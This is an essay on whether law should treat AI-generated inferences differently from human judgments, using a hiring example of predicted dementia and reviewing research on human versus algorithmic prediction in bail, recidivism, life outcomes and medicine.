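Using the same rules requires general law to work when a machine is involved. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that it does. He points out that courts handled early passenger elevators with the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures then added laws specific to elevators. New York forbade women to operate them before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson argues that such laws quickly become outdated and favour large companies, which can influence the rules and afford to comply. When Mississippi made social media platforms verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky withdrew from the state. His history is selective, since legislatures also set standards for ropes and brakes, which passengers had good reason to want.

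Dickinson's best example is defamation. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. A company can be liable for carelessly publishing a damaging falsehood, whether or not a person composed the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company faced liability for libel after printing a repair shop's slogan in its directory as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear".

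He concedes that negligence law has more trouble. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between parts was to blame. He thinks courts can already respond by holding manufacturers liable without proof of fault, or by applying *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine under which an accident that normally happens only through carelessness counts as evidence of carelessness. Lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyotas went ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise fault in the software.

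Dickinson also describes a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all humans and machines doing the same task. In the loan example, if the model and the staff each handle half the applications, the average is 10 wrongful refusals per 100, so the model passes with 8.

These remedies suit crashes better than inferences. If an employer rejects a candidate over a predicted illness, she has no physical injury and seldom has a negligence claim. Unless the voice score counts as a medical examination, existing law treats it largely like the manager's hunch and allows both. That is consistent with the same-rules view, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks both should be illegal.

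The Belgian legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, shares Dickinson's suspicion of laws built around a technology. He argues that treating AI as exceptional lets people blame a tool that they built or chose, and discards compromises that lawmakers and judges have already worked out. In negligence cases, American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A firm with a less accurate model can therefore compensate by having people check more of its results. Herbosch criticises the EU's AI Act for setting separate requirements for accuracy, explanation and oversight, and for limiting them to "high-risk" systems when other systems can do the same harm.

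He also rejects the claim that unpredictable machines make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. The law generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact event. An employer can foresee that a ranking model will wrongly reject some good candidates, even if nobody can say which. This standard is harder to apply to general-purpose AI agents, which can take many kinds of action.

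### When the same words protect less

Herbosch is less confident than Dickinson that general law is sufficient on its own. Judges and legislators developed much of it for human decision-makers, so the same wording can protect people less when a machine decides.

Discrimination law provides one example. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex. Herbosch imagines a program that ranks job applications and favours men. A rejected woman would have great difficulty finding this preference if a developer had deliberately built it in. The program could also have learned it from past hiring without anyone intending it, in which case it may discriminate by proxy, without ever using sex as an input.

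The woman can still argue that a neutral practice has an unjustified, disproportionate effect on women, but to do so she needs statistics that the employer or developer holds. Hidden motives are an old problem, as Herbosch acknowledges, and prejudiced managers rarely admit their prejudice, but her lawyer can at least question the manager under oath.

The Americans with Disabilities Act has a similar weakness. It protects a candidate whom the employer "regards" as impaired, but that protection depends on what someone at the firm believes. If a model sold as a test of communication skills lowers her score for early signs of dementia, perhaps no one at the firm believes anything about her health. A court might find another way to protect her, but "regards" describes a person's belief more naturally than a model's ranking.

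Causation is also hard to prove, because even a carefully built system makes mistakes. Suppose a well-built diagnostic model misses 8 tumours in every 100, and a carelessly built one misses those 8 and 4 more. Carelessness harmed 4 of the 12 patients whose tumours the second model missed, but nobody can tell which 4, so each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that carelessness caused the harm. American civil courts usually require proof that it is more likely than not, so all 12 could lose. Statistics alone would be enough only if the careless model missed more than 16. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but Herbosch notes that this doctrine rarely applies outside medical malpractice.

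The same arithmetic would apply to careless doctors if statistics were the only evidence. But a patient can usually question the doctor and read the notes as well. A model's developer may not have kept the relevant records, which can make proof impossible.

European discrimination law gives claimants some help. A claimant need only establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. Refusing to disclose information can also count against the employer. Herbosch thinks these rules already give honest developers a reason to keep good records. For other developers, he recommends narrow duties to document how a system performs and what they did to improve it, while courts keep the existing standards of fault and discrimination. He also opposes a federal ban on state AI laws, like the ten-year ban that the US Senate removed from a bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1.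 He thinks a ban would not be neutral, because existing protections would stay weaker against AI than against people.

His remedy shows that "the same rules" can mean the same wording or the same protection. Lawmakers can close some of the gaps without mentioning machines, for example by forbidding employers to reject someone because of signs of an impairment, whether or not anybody recognised the signs. It is harder to apply one rule to records. A law could require every employer to record the basis of every rejection, but software can easily log its inputs and scores, while a manager would have to write out his reasons and might not give the real ones. A legislature that wanted equal protection could reasonably require logs from software and accept testimony from managers.

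## The case for rules that follow the use of an inference

Supporters of the same rules for AI and human judgments can treat the manager's hunch and the voice score alike by leaving both legal. Supporters of rules based on use also treat all sources alike, but they start with what the employer does with the prediction, and they may conclude that no employer should do it. In hiring, their position can be stricter than either of the other two, although it can look like a compromise between them.

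### Strict duties on every source

The health-law professor Sharona Hoffman (2019), in *What Genetic Testing Teaches About Long-Term Predictive Health Analytics Regulation*, contrasts the American responses to genetic tests and to algorithms that forecast disease. Academics wrote hundreds of articles about genetic testing, and Congress considered bills on genetic discrimination for thirteen years before passing GINA. Algorithmic forecasts had drawn little reaction. In a blog post arguing for a change to disability law, Hoffman (2018) wrote that it "makes little sense" to forbid discrimination based on genes but not on powerful predictive algorithms.

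Her amendment would extend the ADA to people whom an employer perceives as "likely to develop physical or mental impairments in the future". It mentions neither genes nor algorithms, so it would apply to the candidate's gene test, the manager's impression and the voice score.

The word "likely" may weaken this protection. Hoffman puts the chance that a woman with a BRCA1 mutation will develop breast cancer by age 70 at 55 to 65%, which counts as likely. But an employer could argue that a 20% risk of dementia does not make the illness likely, and reject the candidate. Forbidding employers to act on a raised risk of illness would close that gap.

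*Anticipating Disability*, an article in the California Law Review, supports reform because disability law already accepts that stereotypes can harm people who have no disability. It also recounts an old worry about extending the law further. In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that HIV infection is an impairment from the moment of infection because the virus immediately starts to damage blood cells. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing separately, warned that if possible future effects counted, everyone with a genetic marker for a debilitating disease would be disabled "here and now". Hoffman's amendment avoids most of this problem because it depends on the employer's belief rather than the candidate's physical condition, so someone with the marker would have no claim until an employer held it against her.

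Employers sometimes have better reasons than saving money on sick leave. According to Justia's *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Co* (2019), the railway rejected Ronald Shell, whose body-mass index was 47.5, because it did not hire anyone with an index of 40 or more for safety-sensitive jobs. It feared that such a person could lose consciousness while operating dangerous equipment. A rule that follows use can treat that fear differently from a wish to avoid insurance costs, and can require the railway to prove that the danger is real, to the same standard whether it relies on a weight limit or a computer model.

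### The same inference in a clinic and a shop

In *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, Barbara Evans (2023) calls genetic exceptionalism a recent error from which policymakers have not yet recovered. Scholars in the early 1990s feared that the genome held "toxic knowledge", but genetic tests proved to be much like other diagnostic tests. Evans suspects that some scholars of medical AI are also hoping for something exceptional to write about. She therefore asks anyone who wants special rules to state "what, precisely, warrants special treatment".

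For software that advises doctors, her own answer is the clinic. She imagines someone inferring that a person called Terry is pregnant. The inference could come from a shop's algorithm, based on purchases of scent-free soap and large bags of cotton balls, from a home pregnancy test, or from a test ordered by a doctor. Terry could lose a job offer because of any of the three, so it seems natural to protect them equally.

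Evans still argues against uniform rules. Doctors owe their patients duties of confidence, and health care needs data to track epidemics and treat other patients. The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main federal medical privacy rule in the United States, gives 27 legal routes for sharing or reusing health data, 22 of which need no consent. Requiring consent for everything could also hurt patients. People who agree to share their records differ medically and demographically from people who refuse, so software trained only on volunteers' records may give worse advice to everyone else. A shop that predicts pregnancies to sell nappies has no comparable duties or purpose. Evans concludes that the case for requiring consent gets stronger as the purpose gets less important, so the shop would face the tighter rule.

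Her reasoning allows opposite duties for the same figure, depending on who holds it. If a neurologist records a 20% dementia risk, American medical privacy law entitles the patient to see it, because the right of access covers a doctor's opinions as well as test results. An employer arguably should not have the figure at all. A law that imposed the same duties on all dementia predictions, or on all machine predictions, would get one of these cases wrong.

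Not all of Evans's reasons concern use. She also objects that health inferences from shopping or browsing can be wildly inaccurate. That objection no longer applies if the shop's model is as accurate as the doctor's test, but her points about duties and purposes still hold.

### Harm instead of categories

Geneticists and bioethicists had been moving toward a similar view. In 2019 Garrison, Brothers, Goldenberg and Lynch proposed the term "genomic contextualism" for the position that the setting determines which features of a genetic test matter. Murray, who took much the same position that year, welcomed their proposal and wrote that he had attacked genetic exceptionalism to draw attention back to context. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, a paper on research with dead patients' records, extends the idea to all health data. It gives the example of an HIV test and a test for inherited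 heart disease, which both predict illness. But only the heart test could turn up unrelated findings, and only the HIV test could lead sexual partners to shun the person tested.

Contextualism allows different sources to be treated differently. Garrison and her colleagues wrote, in a passage that the same paper quotes, that tailored policies for genetic information "need not be predicated on a claim of global exceptionalism". A legislature could likewise write a rule for voice models in job interviews without believing that machines are special everywhere. Contextualism's weakness is that it provides no test of which features matter. *Immortal data*, a study of how patients understand genomic data, emphasizes that the data outlive the patients. An insurer might emphasize a different feature, and contextualism alone cannot settle the disagreement.

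In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that legal protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data. Many privacy laws instead give extra protection to "sensitive" categories such as health, religion and genetic data. Solove finds these categories arbitrary and their edges blurred, a problem made worse by algorithms that can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. If a law also protects any data that could reveal someone's health, nearly all personal data becomes sensitive and most organisations are breaking the law.

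Categories track harm poorly. Evans gives the example of a patient's blood type, which sounds harmless but can reveal that a child's supposed father is not the biological father. That discovery can expose the child to violence or loss of support. Categories also need constant revision. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review of the ethics of studying people's lifetime environmental exposures, reports that scholars reopened the exceptionalism dispute over epigenetic data, which record changeable chemical marks on DNA. One paper it covers noted that policymakers who refused special rules for epigenetic data might have to amend their genetic laws.

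Solove writes about kinds of data, but much of his argument also applies to the sources of inferences. A lawmaker who knows that software produced a conclusion knows little about how much damage the conclusion can do, though the source may still be relevant to risk. If machines turned out to spread errors more widely than people, a harm-based law could account for that without treating every machine inference as suspect.

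### A draft rule for the job candidate

In plain words, a rule for hiring might run like this:

- An employer may not reject, dismiss or underpay anyone because of an estimated risk of future illness, or because of a sign of that risk, whatever the source.
- An employer may not go looking for such an estimate, whether by test, software, questionnaire or expert observer.
- An employer may act on the risk only if sudden illness on the job would endanger people, and must then show that the estimate is reliable and that no milder step, such as regular check-ups, would do.
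- An employer may still judge what a person can do now.

If the 20% figure comes from a gene test, the candidate has roughly the protection GINA already gives her, but less in one respect, because GINA has no safety exception for employers who act on genetic information. A legislature that wanted one rule for every source would have to weaken the genetic protection slightly or drop the safety exception for everyone, including railways.

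A manager who notices in an interview that a candidate lost her train of thought has not gone looking for signs of illness. He breaks the rule if he rejects her because she may become ill in ten years, but not if he rejects her for a job answering emergency calls because she could not follow his questions. Bringing a neurologist onto the panel to look for such signs would break the rule even if the neurologist did not use a computer.

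The employer breaks the rule as soon as it runs the recording through the voice model to look for dementia. The rule is harder to apply to a model sold as a test of "communication skills". The candidate would have to show that the model lowers scores for early signs of illness, and the employer could answer that the job needs the kind of speech the model rewards. But she would no longer have to prove that anyone at the firm held a belief about her health.

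Under the special-rules view, she would get notice of the voice score and perhaps a human reviewer. An employer that met those requirements could still reject her over the 20%, and a manager with the same belief would have no such obligations. Under existing law, which most same-rules supporters would rely on, she has little protection from either unless the voice score counts as a medical examination. The draft rule protects her in all three versions, but it denies employers information that may be accurate. It also does not require anyone to tell her that a machine analyzed her voice, so a legislature that thought she should know would have to add that requirement.

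The draft rule has no effect outside hiring. Researchers studying ageing could run the same model on the same voice under ordinary research rules. A strict law with special rules for AI inferences might make them test and document the model as if they were employers.

### Duties triggered by numbers and reasons

Some supporters of special rules care less about machines as such than about methods that affect large numbers of people or that nobody can explain. A lawmaker could write those properties into the law directly. For instance, any method that screens more than 1,000 applicants a year might need an accuracy test, and anyone who rejects a person without being able to give reasons might have to pass the case to somebody who can. (The threshold is invented.)

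Rules that follow the use of an inference would avoid having to define AI. According to the Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the term has no firm technical boundary. Simple machine-learning tools are close to the regressions taught in college statistics, and people stop thinking of a tool as technology once they get used to it. The essay recommends regulating the whole system, including the institution that uses the tool. Colorado's revised statute starts from a list of important decisions but still applies only where a machine plays a part.

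A law on AI would not cover the railway's weight limit, because a clerk with a calculator can work out a body-mass index. A rule based on the number of people assessed would cover it if enough people applied.

It can be hard to count how many people a method screens. Suppose 400 small firms each use the same voice model on 30 applicants a year. No firm comes near 1,000, but the model screens 12,000 people. If the law counts applicants by method, the vendor has to do the testing, which seems right. Suppose instead that one large company has 300 managers who each interview 40 people. They also screen 12,000 people in total, but each manager judges differently, so it is unclear whether the company has one method or 300. A company could avoid the duty by giving its managers no common guidance, and lawmakers should not reward that.

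The ability to give reasons is even harder to measure, because managers and language models can nearly always produce a reason, whether or not it had anything to do with the decision. A regulator could test a reason by changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the decision changes too. This is quick to do with software, but with a manager it means repeating an interview that he already remembers.

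Most of the methods that trigger these duties would be software, but the variant still differs from the special-rules view. A national chain's paper checklist would also trigger the duties, while a model that scored a dozen people would not.

### Where rules by use run into trouble

Uses are hard to list in advance. In 2011 the law professor Paul Ohm suggested that lawmakers might one day regulate inferences. In a reply on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011), a blogger described paying more for car insurance through their twenties, and then less, because the insurer drew conclusions from age and traffic tickets. Such inferences are found throughout the economy, and the blogger doubted that anyone could write a clear standard for which to allow. Ohm later wrote of a "thin line between intellectual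 exploration and harm production".

This objection is serious against a general law on inferences, but weaker against a law that covers only a few named harmful uses. The drawback of a narrow law is that it leaves out other harmful uses. GINA, for example, covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance or long-term care insurance.

Regulators also need to know when a rule applies. Evans thinks intended use is a workable trigger because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses it to decide whether a product is a medical device, and federal oversight of laboratories depends on a similar test. Both tests, however, concern whether a product serves medical care. Hoffman points out that the FDA has no authority over predictions that employers or marketers make for non-medical purposes. A hiring regulator would need its own trigger and would have to look beyond a product's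 label, since vendors would have an incentive to call a health test something else.

Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) argues that machine learning can draw revealing conclusions from data that seem innocuous, so people cannot know which data to guard. In 2019, Hoffman had proposed that medical privacy law cover health predictions, whoever holds them, while leaving shopping records largely alone. That avoids Solove's problem of protecting everything. But a firm might buy a score honestly labelled "reliability" that happens to fall when people become ill, even if neither the firm nor the vendor has ever made a health prediction. The draft rule's clause on signs covers such a score, but someone must first discover that it is linked to illness.

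A rule about use may also come too late. "Why Collection Matters", Justin Brookman and G.S. Hans's essay in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data and Privacy Paper Collection* (2021), treats surveillance as a harm in itself. An employer that stores the candidate's score and never acts on it has still learned something she kept private, and hackers may steal the score. Once an employer has the information, it is also hard to prove why it rejected someone. These are good reasons to forbid the search as well as the use, as GINA and the draft rule do.

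The last difficulty is that some remedies suit models better than people. A regulator can run a model on 10,000 old recordings and compare its scores with what happened to the speakers. It could play the same recordings to a manager, but he would tire, and he might judge differently if he knew it was a test. Hoffman's own proposals reflect this difference, since they include two duties that depend on the source of the inference. *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Hoffman, 2017), which contains an earlier version, paired the ban on discrimination by predicted illness with a duty to disclose in writing any use of big data or other non-traditional means to obtain health information. She also wants a system to oversee the quality of predictive models.

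A supporter of rules based on use can reply that the standard is the same for everyone and only the proof differs. That is reasonable, but proof costs money, and if only software has to supply it, some firms will go back to unaided staff, like the lenders in the earlier example. The problem is small where the law forbids the use outright, because nobody needs to test a dementia score that no employer may seek. It is much larger in lending, where firms have to predict who will repay and the law has to decide how good a prediction must be.

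## Predictive power: what machines can infer and people cannot

Lawmakers who regulate lending must decide how accurate a prediction has to be, which depends partly on how accurate predictions can get. If machines could predict people's illnesses, crimes and debts far better than any human, few human judgments would be equivalent and the case for separate rules would be stronger. Genetic predictions range from nearly certain to barely useful, and the accuracy of machine inferences also varies a good deal.

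### How strong gene tests are

The test for Huntington's disease is about as strong as medical prediction gets. For someone with an affected parent, it changes a 50% risk to nearly zero or nearly 100%, because almost everyone with the full mutation becomes ill if they live long enough. For most common illnesses, such as heart disease and diabetes, many genetic variants each change the risk by a tiny amount, and a polygenic score adds up their effects. According to *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, such scores are usually less accurate than single-gene tests. Most genetic data come from people of European ancestry, so the scores may work less well for everyone else.

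Even the Huntington's test doesn't show when symptoms will begin. Models that would predict this are still in development, and the same article gives a hypothetical forecast of onset between ages 48 and 53 with 90% accuracy. An insurer that distrusts such a forecast might assume onset at 48 and charge the gene carrier more because the forecast was imprecise.

Researchers often compare predictions using the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later falls ill than to one who doesn't. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method has an AUC of 1. The Huntington's test comes close to 1 for eventual illness.

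### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing formulas with experts long before machine learning. Paul Meehl, whose campaign for statistical tables Woods describes, gathered about twenty studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Each study compared an expert's predictions with those of a simple formula on the same question, such as who would do well in training or who would reoffend on parole. The formula's predictions were at least about as accurate in all but one.

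In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgment and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

For many of these formulas, a clerk could add up the points on paper without a computer. They had an advantage because they weighed the same facts the same way every time, while an expert who sees the same file twice may reach different conclusions.

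### Judges and bail

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Their predictions of how defendants will behave are hard to check, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this problem using records from New York City, where some judges release more defendants than others and defendants are assigned to judges largely by chance.

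"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", a study of bail decisions, starts with the defendants whom lenient judges had released. It uses a model to pick out the riskiest of them and calculates how much misconduct, such as missing a court date, would have remained if the court had jailed those people too. At the same rate of jailing, jailing the people the model picked left less misconduct than the stricter judges' decisions did. The study estimates that a court that followed the model could have jailed about 40% fewer people with no increase in misconduct.

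That estimate compares the model with judges as a group, but judges vary. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by deciding at random.

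The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the facts in the file much as the other judges did, so Angelova and colleagues think these judges made better use of information outside it. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

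The manager who predicts as well as the model therefore has real counterparts in about one in ten of this city's judges. These judges predict differently from the algorithm and do well because they know things it doesn't, so a model with access to the same facts might catch up. The study gives an employer little help in finding such people, because the best judges had much the same years of experience and politics as the rest, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

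### Reoffending and the online volunteers

COMPAS, the commercial risk score the court consulted in the *Loomis* case, draws on 137 pieces of information. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, gave people hired online only seven. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants' pooled answers were right 67% of the time and COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A formula that used only age and number of past convictions did about as well as both.

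Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the earlier experiment had made the task too easy for people. The descriptions listed only the most useful facts, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. About half of the defendants had been rearrested, so participants who tended to predict rearrest lost little accuracy. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then changed the conditions, using 645 participants and four sets of cases.

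In one set of defendants, the police had rearrested only 11% for a violent crime. COMPAS predicted correctly for 89% of them, but so would a method that predicted no violence from anyone. The participants knew the 11% figure but still overestimated the risk, and they were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

Ranking people by risk is a better test. In another set, where participants saw ten extra facts about each person, the half they ranked riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. An existing risk checklist reached 74%, and the researchers' own simple model reached 80%. The extra facts improved that model's ranking but hardly helped the participants.

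People therefore predict about as well as a formula when they have a few good facts and quick feedback. Hiring managers have neither, because an interview yields many facts of doubtful value, and a manager who thinks a candidate will develop dementia almost never finds out whether she did. Both experiments are also limited because they mostly counted rearrests, and a formula that predicts rearrest well may partly be predicting where the police patrol.

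### Lives that nobody predicts well

Formulas can predict better than people and still predict poorly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a competition in which researchers predicted how American children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. The 160 teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, most of them collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers scored predictions of six outcomes using R², which is 0 for a method no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's layoff. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and a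 model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested 484 outcomes for the same families, with up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were still hard to predict. Even for the easiest, the elaborate procedure usually predicted little better than a very simple one. However, the sample was small, at about 2,100 families, and the methods were well established.

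A Dutch competition, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), removed both of those limits. Teams tried to predict which adults would have a child within three years. Some used government registers covering about six million people, with details of income, homes, families and social networks. The best of these models found 64% of the people who had a child. Of the people it picked out, 55% had one, compared with 15% of the population. A language model fine-tuned on people's life histories performed slightly worse than a set of decision trees.

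Other teams trained their models on survey data from fewer than a thousand people. When the organisers compared the best survey model with the best model built on state records, using the same people, the survey model made smaller errors. Much of its advantage came from people's answers about whether they intended to have children. When the organisers removed those answers from two of the survey models, performance dropped substantially. For predicting births, then, asking people worked better than inferring the answer from state records.

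Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LifeSentence* that older methods may do badly because they ignore the order of events. They write each life event as a sentence and train a language model with 24 billion parameters on these sentences. The Dutch competition is some evidence against that explanation, since two of its entries used the order of events and neither won. But the competition tested only predictions of births, which depend heavily on chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy and found that it would keep even an ideal model from predicting perfectly, though it explained only part of the gap.

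Interviews give a better idea of why predictions fail. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) talked to 40 of the American families, many of them with children whose grades had been far from the best model's prediction. One girl, called Bella in the paper, had a stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and her schoolwork collapsed. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 because he took that term's online classes in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it.

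Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error comes from misestimating the average outcome for people with the same recorded facts, and better methods or more cases can reduce it. Irreducible error comes from differences in outcome among people whose recorded facts are identical. Neither a human nor a machine can remove it without changing which facts are recorded or which outcome is predicted.

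An employer can keep updating its records. Bella's file at age nine could not contain her father's later death, but a file updated every month would have. A firm that scores one interview faces six or ten years of unforeseeable events, while a firm that records its staff's calls every week can keep shortening the time between its data and the outcome it predicts. Some of a model's apparent predictive power therefore comes from continued monitoring, and a rule limiting data collection would address that whether a person or a machine makes the prediction.

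### Forecasting illness and finding it

Health is more predictable than most of life. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model that adapts the design of a language model to predict a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, instead of the next word. The researchers trained it on the records of 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model uses earlier diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking to estimate a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases.

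The model's average AUC was about 0.76, and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It was also well calibrated, as its estimated rates closely matched the number of people who fell ill. On Danish records, without adjustment, its average AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable British test. These predictions are useful but much less conclusive than the Huntington's test. In simulations of people's health from age 60 onwards, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and under 14% twenty years later, compared with 12 to 13% using age and sex alone.

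For a single disease, Delphi-2M does little that doctors could not already do. It predicted dementia and heart disease about as well as the risk scores that clinics routinely use, and predicted diabetes less well than one standard blood test. But no doctor estimates a thousand risks at once from one short record, as the model does. The record can also distort its estimates. The model gave people with any hospital record eight times the risk of blood poisoning, and Shmatko and colleagues think some links of this kind come from gaps in the data.

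They suggest that insurers and health planners could use such models to forecast illness across populations, and argue that this needs less regulation than treatment decisions. That is reasonable for a regional forecast. But the model calculates its totals from individual estimates, so an insurer that could run it for a region could also run it for one applicant.

Machines have done better at finding illness that is already there. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to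 chance. Randomisation makes the trial stronger evidence than most comparisons of people and machines, but it tested radiologists using AI, so it cannot show how the software would perform alone.

A tumour is already in the image when a model detects it, but Bella's file contained no sign of what was coming. Similarly, a voice model may one day be good at detecting dementia that has begun to affect the job candidate's speech, but much worse at predicting whether a healthy 40-year-old will have it at 60. The gap in American disability law exposed by the *Shell* case concerns future illness, where predictions are weakest and a rejected candidate is most likely to stay well.

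### Inferences that no person can make

Machines can make some inferences that people cannot make at all. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. On X-rays the models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, though radiologists do not know how to read race from an X-ray. Obvious explanations, such as differences in body mass or disease, accounted for little of the models' accuracy. The models could still predict race from badly blurred images.

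Hospitals usually have a patient's race on file, so a model that infers it from a medical image reveals little. The danger is that a model trained to detect pneumonia could rely on race without anyone intending it, and a radiologist checking the image would see nothing wrong. Deleting the race column from the data would not fix this. When a manager discriminates by proxy, the manager at least tends to use features, such as a name or an address, that other people can recognise as proxies.

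That is a good reason to test such models by group. It is a weaker reason for a general law on machine inference, because people have long relied on instruments that detect what they cannot. A blood test measures cholesterol, which nobody can see, and a breath test finds alcohol that an officer might miss. Courts and doctors trust these instruments because somebody has checked the readings against the facts. Gichoya's team could check its model's predictions against the race patients had reported. The dementia score predicts an outcome decades away, so a regulator would have to test it on old recordings of people whose health is now known.

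Language models mostly draw inferences that a patient human could also draw. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, now several generations old, the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as their age, income and home town. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. The correct answers came from people who had read the same comments, so the model could at best match what they had found. It did so at roughly a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast.

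Under the strict definition, each of those guesses has an equivalent human judgment. In practice, hardly anybody would pay a person to read a stranger's old comments and estimate her income. The model would count as something new under a law based on whether anyone would have bothered to draw the inference, but not under one based only on whether a human could have.

### Equal reliability, unequal exposure

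Two methods whose alarms are about equally trustworthy can still affect very different numbers of people. Suppose, in an invented example, that 200 people in a group of 10,000 (2%) will develop an illness. A model identifies 80% of those who will fall ill (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who won't (its specificity). A doctor has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

The model correctly flags 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 980 (10%) of the 9,800 people who will stay well. The doctor correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 490.

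| | People flagged | Will fall ill | Will stay well | Ill people missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1,140 (11.4%) | 160 | 980 | 40 | 14% |
| Doctor | 590 (5.9%) | 100 | 490 | 100 | 17% |

A person flagged by the model has a 14% chance of falling ill, compared with 17% for a person flagged by the doctor. A law that required flags to be right at least 10% of the time would allow both. But the model flags nearly twice as many people. It reveals a true and private fact about 60 more people than the doctor does, and wrongly casts suspicion on 490 more.

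Overall accuracy would be an even worse standard. The model classifies 89.8% of the 10,000 people correctly and the doctor 94.1%, but a method that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

The table also doesn't show whether the doctor or the model is the better judge. The doctor may just be more reluctant to flag patients, and if she flagged as many as the model does, she might find as many of those who are ill. To find out, a regulator would need her to rank patients by risk, as participants in the reoffending experiments did, and then compare her ranking with the model's.

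Reliability also depends on who gets tested. In a memory clinic where 20% of patients will develop the illness, 67% of the model's flags and 71% of the doctor's would be right if error rates stay the same. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 67% to an employer whose applicants have a 2% risk, even though about six out of seven flags would be wrong for those applicants. An accuracy test is only worth requiring if the people tested resemble the people the buyer will judge.

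The extra flags can help or harm people, depending on how they are used. If flagged people are sent for a follow-up scan, 60 more get an early diagnosis and 490 more have an unnecessary appointment. An employer who used the flags to reject applicants would turn away 550 more people, 490 of whom would never have become ill.

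## Opacity: whether machine inferences are harder to question

An employer who rejects everyone a model flags will turn away many people who would have stayed healthy. To contest a rejection, a candidate has to learn what the employer relied on. People tend to use "opacity" for three different obstacles that can stop her from learning this.

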